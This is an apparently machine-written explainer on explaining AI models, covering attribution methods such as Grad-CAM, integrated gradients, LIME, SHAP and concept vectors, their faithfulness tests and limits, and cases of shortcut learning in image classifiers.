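# Using explanations of AI models to find faults, guide trust and teach people

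## What are explanations of a model used for?

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model gave a particular output, or of what its outputs depend on in general. Models need explaining because of how engineers build them. Engineers choose a general structure, then run an automatic procedure that adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs on a large set of examples are mostly right. The resulting trained model can work very well even when its builders cannot say what in the input it depends on. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that tries to provide these explanations.

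Researchers in the field have never quite agreed on what the account is for. According to a large survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), almost none of the papers it covered fully agreed on the goals. A helpful scheme had already appeared three years earlier, in the introduction to a paper about something else. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, presented a method for marking the regions of an image that count towards a model's answer, and on the way they tied the purpose of an explanation to how good the model is compared with people:

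- When the model is clearly weaker than people, explanations help researchers find its failure modes, meaning the kinds of input on which it goes wrong, so that they know where to put their effort.
- When the model is about as good as people and reliable enough to use, explanations help users place an appropriate amount of trust in it.
- When the model is much stronger than people, explanations serve machine teaching, in which a machine shows a person how to make better decisions.

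Their example of a weak model was visual question answering, where a system answers a question about a photograph, such as what colour the fire hydrant is. Their example of a model on a par with people was image classification, on a set of categories with enough training data. Their examples of a strong model were systems that play chess and Go.

Those examples describe AI in 2016. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, on 55 sets of visual tasks. On questions about documents and charts, a later form of the task used as the "weak" example in 2016, Astra scored 92.8, compared with 89.3 for humans.

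### One model can be at all three stages

Each stage in the scheme applies to a model on a given task, so the scheme shouldn't be read as a history in which each model moves from the first stage to the third as it improves. For example, in the same tests, Astra scored 86.0 on questions about medical images, against 45.5 for people. On microscopy and pathology, which involved outlining cells in images of tissue and naming their types, it scored 23.8, against 82.0 for people and 57.1 for a dedicated model. Astra often located a cell nucleus correctly but gave it the wrong name.

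Both human figures need careful interpretation. The 45.5 matches a baseline in *MedXpertQA* (2025), a collection of difficult medical examination questions, which was set by senior medical students and trainees preparing for their licensing exams. Astra beat that group, but the comparison doesn't include practising specialists. In pathology, the human level depends on how many types the cells are sorted into. *A novel dataset for nuclei and tissue segmentation in melanoma* (Schuiveling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well observers agreed with each other, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cells and false alarms. Agreement averaged 0.83 with three cell types and only 0.54 with ten. Even the lower value would put Astra well behind, although the two scoring procedures may not match exactly.

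Persuasion is a better example of a task on which AI beats undoubted experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, in written conversations about British policy. The AI models shifted people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. But when the researchers limited an AI to human message length and typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had since received coaching. So the stage can depend on the conditions of a task as well as on the task itself.

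*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) uses the term "jagged competence" for strong overall performance that coexists with failures on particular inputs. A model that beats people on average can still have such failures, which the average hides, and someone has to find them. A hospital might want all three kinds of help from one system: finding faults in its reading of tissue slides, deciding when to accept its reading of an X-ray, and learning from its answers to exam questions.

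### What an explanation describes

Many models in this field are classifiers, which give a score to each of a fixed set of categories and output the category with the highest score. Between the input and those scores, a neural network computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called internal activations, that depend on the input. A gradient measures how fast an output would rise or fall if one input value or activation increased slightly. Grad-CAM, for instance, uses gradients to work out which image regions raised a category's score.

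Grad-CAM is also a post hoc explanation, which means it describes a model after training without changing it. The alternative is to build a model simple enough for people to read directly. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld, 2018) describes the tradeoff. Users can see exactly what a readable model does, but it may perform worse than a complex one. A post hoc explanation works with whichever model performs best, but it necessarily differs from how that model works, so users have to wonder what it leaves out.

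The main families of explanation differ in the kind of thing they offer as a reason:

- A feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the output, and when someone draws those scores over an image the result is a heatmap.
- A counterfactual explanation is a change to the input that would change the output, such as the extra income that would have turned a refused loan into an approved one.
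- A concept vector is a direction in the internal activations that stands for a concept people recognise, such as stripes.
- Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example influenced an output.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large learned set, in the hope that people can name those features.
- An explanation in words is text, usually from a language model, that gives reasons for an answer.

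### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a person. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and one that is plausible but unfaithful is hard to recognize as wrong. For example, if engineers train a text generator on explanations that people wrote and attach it to a classifier, the generator will produce fluent, sensible reasons that may have no connection with what happened inside the classifier. A common way of scoring explanations makes this problem worse. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the words an explanation highlights with the words people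 would highlight. An explanation can score well on that measure even when the model or the explanation itself is wrong.

Faithfulness is much harder to score, because nobody has a correct account of the model to compare with. Selvaraju and colleagues used a proxy test. They covered patches of an image one at a time, recorded how much the classifier's score changed, and checked whether their method, Grad-CAM, had marked the same patches as important. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for a sharper version of it, where 1 would mean that both procedures ranked the patches identically. Earlier methods scored between 0.168 and 0.220. This supports the claim that Grad-CAM is more faithful than those methods, but the agreement is still weak. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about testing faithfulness, still treats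 the problem as open, since different proxy tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

The distinction matters most in practice when a model depends on a spurious signal, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful link to the task. In a small example, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image-search results for each word. It did well on held-back images from the same search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test. Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so the classifier had learned to use gender as a shortcut. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, a retrained classifier reached 90%.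 A plausible but unfaithful heatmap would have hidden the fault by highlighting, for example, the stethoscope, where a person would look.

### What would count as success

Each purpose needs its own test. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020) argues more generally that researchers should judge explanations by how much they help with a concrete task from the intended use. For all three purposes, the fair comparison is with people who have the model's output but no explanation.

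An explanation succeeds at fault-finding when it helps someone find a fault they would otherwise have missed. In the doctor and nurse example, the explanation helped a researcher find a fault, but it is doubtful that the researcher would have missed it otherwise. The drop to 82% had already revealed that something was wrong, and sorting the errors by gender would probably have shown the same pattern. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reported no known successful use of explanations for debugging at the time, and warned that identifying the features behind an output does not guarantee a fix.

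Explanations meant to guide trust succeed when they help people make better decisions about when to rely on the model. Appropriate reliance means following the model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. A user who trusts the model more has not necessarily improved on any of these. Weld cites psychological research in which just attaching an explanation to a claim made people think the claim more likely to be true, which is a reason to expect that explanations will also make people accept more wrong answers.

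Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether explanations help people judge which of two models is more trustworthy. They showed 54 online workers pairs of visual explanations for the same photograph, one from a more accurate classifier and one from a less accurate one, and asked which classifier seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2. The workers favoured the more accurate classifier by 1.27 on average, compared with 1.00 when the explanations came from an older method. The test could not show whether explanations help people reject a wrong answer, because the researchers used only photographs that both classifiers had labelled correctly.

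Teaching succeeds if the person performs better once the model is gone. The persuasion experiments illustrate why a change in technique does not show that teaching worked. Hackenburg and colleagues invited 43 of the defeated debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, read the instructions it had been given, and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The tool mostly showed them the AI's outputs and explained little about why they worked. Afterwards the debaters wrote messages 19% longer and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, so they had picked up some of the AI's habits. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5).

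### The same explanation can pass one test and fail another

The heatmaps over faces pointed the engineers towards a fault. They would have been nearly useless to a user deciding whether to accept one particular label, since the classifier presumably depended on the face both when it labelled a male doctor correctly and when it labelled a female doctor as a nurse. A student who used them to learn how to tell doctors from nurses would have learned a stereotype.

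Faithfulness alone does not fix this. Weld describes a readable model that predicted a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. It added up a separate contribution from each feature or pair of features, and doctors could inspect each contribution on a graph, so the explanation matched the model exactly. One graph showed that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk, although doctors know that asthma should raise it. The researchers concluded that asthma patients had probably done better because they received prompt and aggressive treatment.

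Weld presents the graph as revealing a fault in the model, which would badly underestimate the danger to an asthma patient who had not had that treatment. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) cites the same finding under the heading of knowledge discovery, as a fact about how hospitals had treated people. Both readings are right. The graph explains the model accurately, but a junior doctor who concluded from it that asthma patients can safely go home would be dangerously wrong.

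## How do the main explanation methods work?

Doctors could read the pneumonia model's contributions directly, but a neural network contains no list of contributions. A post hoc method therefore has to define what a contribution is before it can compute one, and different definitions give different scores. In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied three feature attribution methods to a model that detects security holes in code. For the same function name in the same line, one method gave a positive score, another a negative score and the third almost zero.

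### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest feature attribution uses the gradient itself as the score. If F(x) is the model's output for an input x, and xᵢ is one part of that input, such as a pixel, then

score of xᵢ = ∂F(x) / ∂xᵢ

For a model that is a weighted sum, such as F(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradients are the weights, so they describe the model completely. For a neural network, they describe only how the model behaves very close to the input where they are computed.

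Gradient scores can mislead when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model with one input, x, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets a score of 0, even though changing x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any information, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance xᵢ has moved:

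score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which equals the whole rise in the output. In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

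In integrated gradients, the scores of all the parts always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. But the scores depend on the choice of baseline, x′. Because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, even if the model needs the black stripes to recognise a zebra.

Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients with axioms, properties they thought any attribution should have, and argued that it was the only method of its type to satisfy a certain set of them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, but that four different sets of axioms do single out the method within a class of methods. Even a correct uniqueness proof helps only someone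 who wants those properties, and a user's question may call for others.

### LIME

LIME replaces the gradient with an experiment. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results. For an image, it usually divides the picture into patches and blanks out a random selection of them in each copy. If z is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches a copy keeps, LIME chooses a constant b and a weight for each patch, w, to make this total as small as possible:

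Σ closeness(z) × (F(z) − b − w·z)² + penalty(w)

F(z) is the model's output for that copy. The closeness term makes a copy count more the more it resembles the original, and the penalty keeps the linear model simple. Each patch's score is its weight in the linear model.

LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works even when a company keeps the model's internal activations private. However, its scores depend on how the user chooses to alter the copies of the input and how quickly a copy's weight falls as it becomes less like the original. A photograph with a third of its patches blanked out is also unlike anything in most training sets, so the model's behaviour on it may be a poor guide to its behaviour on ordinary photographs.

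### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. For a model, the members are the features. The method adds the features one at a time, records how much each raises the output when it arrives, and averages over every possible order of arrival:

score of feature i = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

S is the set of features that arrived before i, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are present.

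A hypothetical cow detector uses two cues, the cow's shape and the grass around it. It outputs 0.1 with neither cue, 0.6 with grass only, 0.3 with shape only, and 0.9 with both.

| Order of arrival | Grass adds | Cow adds |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, then cow | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Cow, then grass | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The two scores add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9, so Shapley values are complete too. The score for grass is more than twice the score for the cow, which would give an engineer good reason to suspect a spurious signal.

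However, the scores don't show how grass and the cow interact. Grass alone adds 0.5 and the cow alone adds 0.2, which makes 0.7. The remaining 0.1 appears only when both are present, and the averaging splits it equally between them. A detector in which grass always added 0.55 and the cow always added 0.25 would get the same explanation.

It is also unclear what it means for a feature to be absent. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish two common answers. One replaces the missing feature with values from other inputs, chosen without regard to the features that are present. For the cow detector, this might put the cow on a road. The other uses only values that are likely given the features that are present. Since most photographs of cows contain grass, this would usually put grass back in, and the cow would get credit for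 the grass's effect. The two answers agree only when the features are statistically independent. Otherwise, the second can give a high score to a feature the model never uses, because that feature tends to occur with one the model does use.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because n features can be ordered in n! ways, and even a small image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features. SHAP is a family of methods that estimate Shapley values from a sample of the possible combinations of features. For images, it often blocks out whole groups of pixels at once.

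Two methods can both satisfy completeness and still divide the credit differently. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, which are both 0 at the baseline and are now 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assign all the credit for the output of 1 to the input that equals 1, because it is the smaller one along the whole path from the baseline. Shapley values assign half the credit to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues, who describe this case, concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

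### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, a common type of image model. The layers of such a network produce feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing how strongly some learned pattern appears at each position in the image. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last layer of this kind, because its patterns are complex enough to correspond to parts of objects but it still records where they are. The calculation has three steps:

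1. For each feature map Aₖ, compute the gradient of the category's score y with respect to every position in the map, and average these gradients to get one weight, αₖ.
2. Multiply each map by its weight and add the results, giving Σ αₖAₖ.
3. Replace every negative number with zero.

In an invented example, two maps each have two rows and two columns. Map 1 is [4, 0; 0, 0], where the semicolon separates the rows, and its weight is 0.5. Map 2 is [0, 0; 0, 2], and its weight is −1. Multiplying each map by its weight gives [2, 0; 0, 0] and [0, 0; 0, −2], which add up to [2, 0; 0, −2]. Setting the negative value to zero leaves a heatmap of [2, 0; 0, 0], which highlights only the top left corner.

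Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because the regions with those values probably belong to other categories. If the image contains a dog and a cat, the cat may lower the score for "dog", and the heatmap for "dog" should then leave the cat dark. They found that heatmaps located objects less accurately without this step. The drawback is that a user looking at the heatmap in the example would think the bottom right corner had no effect, when it actually lowered the label's score. Someone investigating why a model missed a tumour may well care most about the regions that Grad-CAM removes.

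The heatmap is also coarse, with just 14 by 14 positions for some of the networks tested. Guided Grad-CAM adds finer detail by multiplying the heatmap by the output of guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values each time it passes back through a layer.

### What heatmaps leave unanswered

A heatmap shows where the important parts of one input are. If it highlights a zebra's flank, the user still doesn't know whether the stripes, the colour or the outline mattered, or whether the same thing would matter in other photographs.

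Concept vectors address this. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". A user collects examples of a concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs. The network processes both sets, and a simple linear classifier learns to separate the internal activations they produce at a chosen layer. The concept vector v is the direction at right angles to the boundary between the two sets, pointing towards the striped side. The method then computes, for each photograph of a zebra,

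sensitivity = ∇h(a) · v

where a is the photograph's activations at that layer and h is the function that turns activations into the zebra score. A positive value means that pushing the activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs with a positive value, so it answers a question about the whole category: does "zebra" depend on stripes? It ignores how large each sensitivity is.

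Any set of photographs, even a meaningless one, will produce a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This guards against noise but not against badly chosen examples. When they sorted pictures of neckties by their closeness to a vector for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing neckties, so a concept vector can carry associations that the user didn't intend. The method is also limited to concepts that someone has thought of, although later work on the chess system AlphaZero searched for concept vectors that no human had defined.

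Influence functions answer a different question: which training examples made the model behave this way? In principle someone could remove one example, retrain the model and see what changed, but doing this for every example would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result without retraining. Let the loss L be a number measuring how wrong the model is on an example, and let n be the number of training examples. The estimate is

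change in test loss after removing z ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(test) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

The gradients are taken with respect to the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. ∇L(z) measures how strongly the example z was pulling on the parameters. H, the Hessian, measures the curvature of the average training loss, which reflects how firmly all the examples together hold the parameters in place. Dividing by H turns the pull into an estimate of how the parameters would move if z were removed, and ∇L(test) converts that movement into a change in the loss on the test example. A positive result means that the loss would rise without z, so z was helping.

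For example, suppose the model is a single number, the average of 100 training values, and it equals 3. With half the squared error as the loss, the estimated effect of removing a training value of 13 is (3 − 13)/100, a drop of 0.1. Recomputing the average without it gives a drop of 0.101.

Koh and Liang made the same comparison for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They removed each of the 500 most influential training images in turn and retrained, and the changes closely matched the estimates. The estimates rely on the assumption that training has found the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which is false for neural networks. Koh and Liang argue that the estimates are still informative for neural networks, but the evidence for this is weaker. In another experiment, a model learned to tell 1s from 7s, and some training images of a 7 made it less likely to recognise a particular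 test image as a 7. Looking for training images that resemble the test image would have missed this.

Counterfactual explanations are for someone who wants a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, discussed them in connection with European data protection law, as a way for people to understand a decision, contest it or change the next one. The computation is a search for an altered input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

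λ × (F(x′) − desired output)² + distance(x, x′)

The first term rewards getting the desired output, the second rewards staying close to the original input, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose a lender's model adds an applicant's income in thousands to four times their years in their current job, and approves a loan if the score is at least 50. An applicant with an income of 34,000 and two years in the job scores 42. A feature attribution measured from a baseline of zero gives income 34 and time in the job 8, which makes income look like the feature to improve. A counterfactual explanation would show that another 8,000 of income or another two years in the job would be enough for approval.

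Which of these the applicant receives depends on how the distance term compares thousands of pounds with years, and the model provides no basis for that comparison. The problem is worse for images, because the smallest change that flips a label is often noise too faint to see. Such a change meets the definition of a counterfactual explanation but is useless to most people.

Sparse autoencoders help with the question of what a model represents when nobody knows which concepts to test for. Many neurons in a network respond to several unrelated things, possibly because the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the activations. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Given an activation vector x, it computes

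z = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dz + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z has many more entries than x, often 32 times as many, and each column of D is the direction for one entry. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

The first part makes the reconstruction x̂ accurate. The second pushes most entries of z to zero, so a few active features must account for each activation vector. A researcher then looks at the inputs that activate a feature and tries to name it.

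There are serious doubts about whether sparse autoencoders recover the features that a network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and many rare. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested found only 7–9% of these features, even though their reconstructions accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth found 43%. They then trained autoencoders on a real language model while holding part of each one at or near its random starting values. These scored about as well as normal autoencoders, both for how easily their features could be interpreted (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of editing the model's behaviour through those features (0.73 against 0.72).

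One of these handicapped versions started with random directions but let each one move until its cosine similarity with its starting direction fell to 0.8, which allows a sideways shift of 0.6 for a direction of length 1. Still, the results mean that a feature's sensible name is, on its own, weak evidence about how the network computes. If changing a feature changes the output as we would expect from its name, that direction does affect the output, but the network's own computation may be divided into quite different parts.

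### Sanity checks

A heatmap can look like an explanation of the model when it is only a picture of the input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and recomputed the heatmaps at each stage. A heatmap that stays the same can't be describing what the network learned, because randomising the parameters erases it.

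The plain gradient and Grad-CAM both changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change on any network or dataset tested. Guided Grad-CAM, the sharper version of Grad-CAM, therefore failed this test of faithfulness, although it had scored highest on another, Selvaraju and colleagues' patch-covering test.

When the model's top layers were randomised, the integrated gradients heatmap for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird, but the signs of the scores had changed so much that their rank correlation with the original scores was about zero. The method multiplies an averaged gradient by the input (less the baseline), so the object's outline survives even when the gradient is meaningless. People commonly display only the size of each score, so they will see a convincing bird whether or not the layers have been randomised.

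A second check used a network trained on images with shuffled labels. The network could only memorise the labels and did no better than chance on new images, so it had learned no real relationship between image and label that a heatmap could reveal. The gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps again changed. The integrated gradients heatmaps also changed, mainly in their signs, but they still showed the digit or item of clothing clearly enough to mislead an analyst. Adebayo and colleagues compare the worst methods to edge detectors, image-processing tools that trace outlines without using a model.

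These tests can disqualify a method but can't show that it is faithful, because a heatmap might respond to the parameters and still misdescribe what they do. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran a test closer to actual use. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: with a faint watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, with the watermark on half of each, and with no watermarks. The watermark helped to predict the label only in the first condition. Networks trained in that condition relied on it, as their AUROC (a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the label.

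Five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, highlighted the watermark in all three training conditions. Whether the test image contained the watermark explained at least 45% of the variation in how strongly the heatmap highlighted that area, while the training condition explained at most 3%. An engineer who saw the watermark highlighted would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the network depended on it.

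Two details slightly weaken the case against these methods. Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the scores, but Adebayo and colleagues found that the signs of integrated gradients did respond to the model. Also, networks that had never seen a watermark performed somewhat worse on watermarked images, so a faithful method should have given the watermark some importance even for those networks. Neither detail justifies giving the watermark about the same importance whether or not the network had learned to use it. The five methods tested did not include the plain gradient or Grad-CAM.

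Another popular test deletes the highest-scoring parts of the input and measures how far the model's output falls. He and colleagues found that this test can give absurd results. For one piece of program code, deleting the top 20% of words according to the plain gradient lowered the model's output by 72.33%, and integrated gradients did about the same, but deleting 20% of the words at random lowered it by 88.13%. The damaged input is so unlike normal code that a fall in the output is weak evidence of which words mattered. As an alternative, He and colleagues gradually train a model to respond to a trigger pattern and check whether the heatmap increasingly marks the trigger as the model comes to depend on it.

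### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Even if a method passes every sanity check, a user may not be able to predict from a feature's score what the model would do if that feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large class of methods, there is no general guarantee that such predictions will be better than guessing.

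The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output at the baseline (or the average output, if there are many baselines). A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

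Suppose two models estimate the chance that a lender will approve a loan, using income alone. Both output 0 for an income of 0 and 0.6 for an income of 50,000. Model A's output rises steadily with income, while model B's rises to 0.8 at 40,000 and is falling at 50,000. With a baseline of 0, every complete method must give income a score of 0.6 in both models, so an applicant who earns 50,000 can't tell from the score whether a pay rise would help or hurt. Linearity extends this to models with many features, because a model can contain either curve as one term in a sum.

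In the general version, a user has to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near an input, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly recognising one behaviour, and specificity is the probability of correctly recognising the other, each taken for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

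Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each. The proof requires the baseline to lie outside the range of changes that the user cares about. It also requires a type of model flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way further off, as neural networks of moderate size are.

So the theorem rules out a common way of reading the scores. A positive score doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the feature. The scores can still be correct comparisons with the baseline, as 0.6 is in the loan example. But applicants want to know how the output would change if their actual income rose or fell slightly.

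Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, but they do not reliably answer the user's question. Sarpong and Commey misread the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

The theorem doesn't apply to every model or method. If the model is linear, the common methods all recover its behaviour. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can be used to tell reliably whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. It also doesn't cover Grad-CAM, whose values don't add up to a change in output, or concept vectors and influence functions, but the lack of a proof against these methods isn't a reason to trust them.

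The theorem's main limitation is that it concerns the worst case. The scores could still be useful most of the time if real training rarely produces models like B. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, LIME and a smoothed version of the gradient sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did on images.

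The image result is narrower than it seems because the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature, and a single pixel rarely matters. People read a heatmap by region, but the experiment didn't test whether a bright region is informative. For tables, where a feature is something like a person's income, the result applies directly to how people use SHAP.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach: changing the feature and running the model again. They calculate that, for a model whose output can't change faster than its input, roughly 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a 5% change in ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, moves the output by more than 1%. The check would never raise a false alarm and would catch over 90% of real dependences. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the user has to suspect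 specific features first.

### Choosing a method

Recent work has mostly stopped looking for one best method. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared attribution methods on tables of data, including artificial ones, and found that none was best in all conditions. It warns against choosing a method by reputation, and suggests that software should show users which method it uses and how accurate that method has proved, instead of fixing one by convention. Sarpong and Commey propose that anyone who publishes attributions should also report the assumptions behind them, such as the baseline and the meaning of an absent feature. Readers could then spot the zebra problem with a black baseline, for instance, but they still wouldn't know which baseline was right.

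Attributions also depend on the type of model being explained. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models that gave equivalent predictions. Models of the same type, such as two decision-tree models, tended to get similar attributions, while a tree model and a linear model often got different ones. Two models can reach the same answers in different ways, and faithful explanations of them should then differ, so the disagreement needn't be a failure of the attribution methods. But a bank that switches to a slightly more accurate type of model may change the reasons it gives to rejected applicants without changing many of its decisions.

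It is more useful to start with the question one wants to answer. Someone who wants to know whether the cow detector needs grass can paste cows onto beach photographs and see whether it still detects them. This test takes little effort and doesn't depend on a baseline or a definition of contribution. If nobody has thought of grass, a heatmap can still be worth making first because it may suggest what to test.

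## Which faults have explanations exposed?

In the best-known cases of fault-finding, a heatmap suggested that a model relied on something irrelevant, and a separate test confirmed it. The heatmap added less in some cases, because the researchers could already tell from a drop in accuracy that something was wrong.

### Doctors and nurses, huskies and wolves

Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish doctors from nurses. Its heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that it used gender as a shortcut. They highlighted the face even in some images that the classifier labelled correctly. The classifier also mistook several female doctors for nurses and several male nurses for doctors, which suggested the same shortcut. The researchers then balanced the genders in the training images and retrained the classifier.

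After retraining, the heatmaps highlighted short sleeves on a nurse and the white coat and stethoscope on a doctor. Those are better clues than gender, although the model might still misclassify a doctor in short-sleeved scrubs. Accuracy rose from 82% to 90%, but this is only a rough measure of the repair, because the paper describes the second test set as "more balanced" and doesn't make clear whether the first figure came from the same images.

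In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a faulty classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In the 20 training photographs, every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers had therefore confirmed the fault before anyone saw an explanation, and they wanted to test whether other people would spot it.

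Twenty-seven graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, saw ten photographs with a classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, but the classifier labelled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations.

| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

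Almost half of the students had thought of the snow from the answers alone. The study also had no comparison group that took a second look without LIME, so some of the improvement may have come from extra time or from guessing that the question was a trick. Controlled experiments on fault-finding are designed to separate these effects.

### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

In 2020, several research groups reported models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. To find out what such models learn, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They had to rebuild the models because research groups tended to publish instructions rather than the trained models, as DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Because training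 is partly random, the same instructions can produce different models, so the team made and audited hundreds of variants.

The published models used positive and negative X-rays from different places, a weakness that DeGrave and colleagues reproduced in their own data. Their positives came from a collection of 408 images gathered from scientific publications and websites, and their negatives from a collection of 112,120 images from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the disease perfectly. The models they trained did well on held-back images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

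The researchers made heatmaps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. Here the baselines were X-rays of people without COVID-19. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows added for publication, the edges of the image, and the diaphragm. Radiologists don't routinely use these other features to look for COVID-19.

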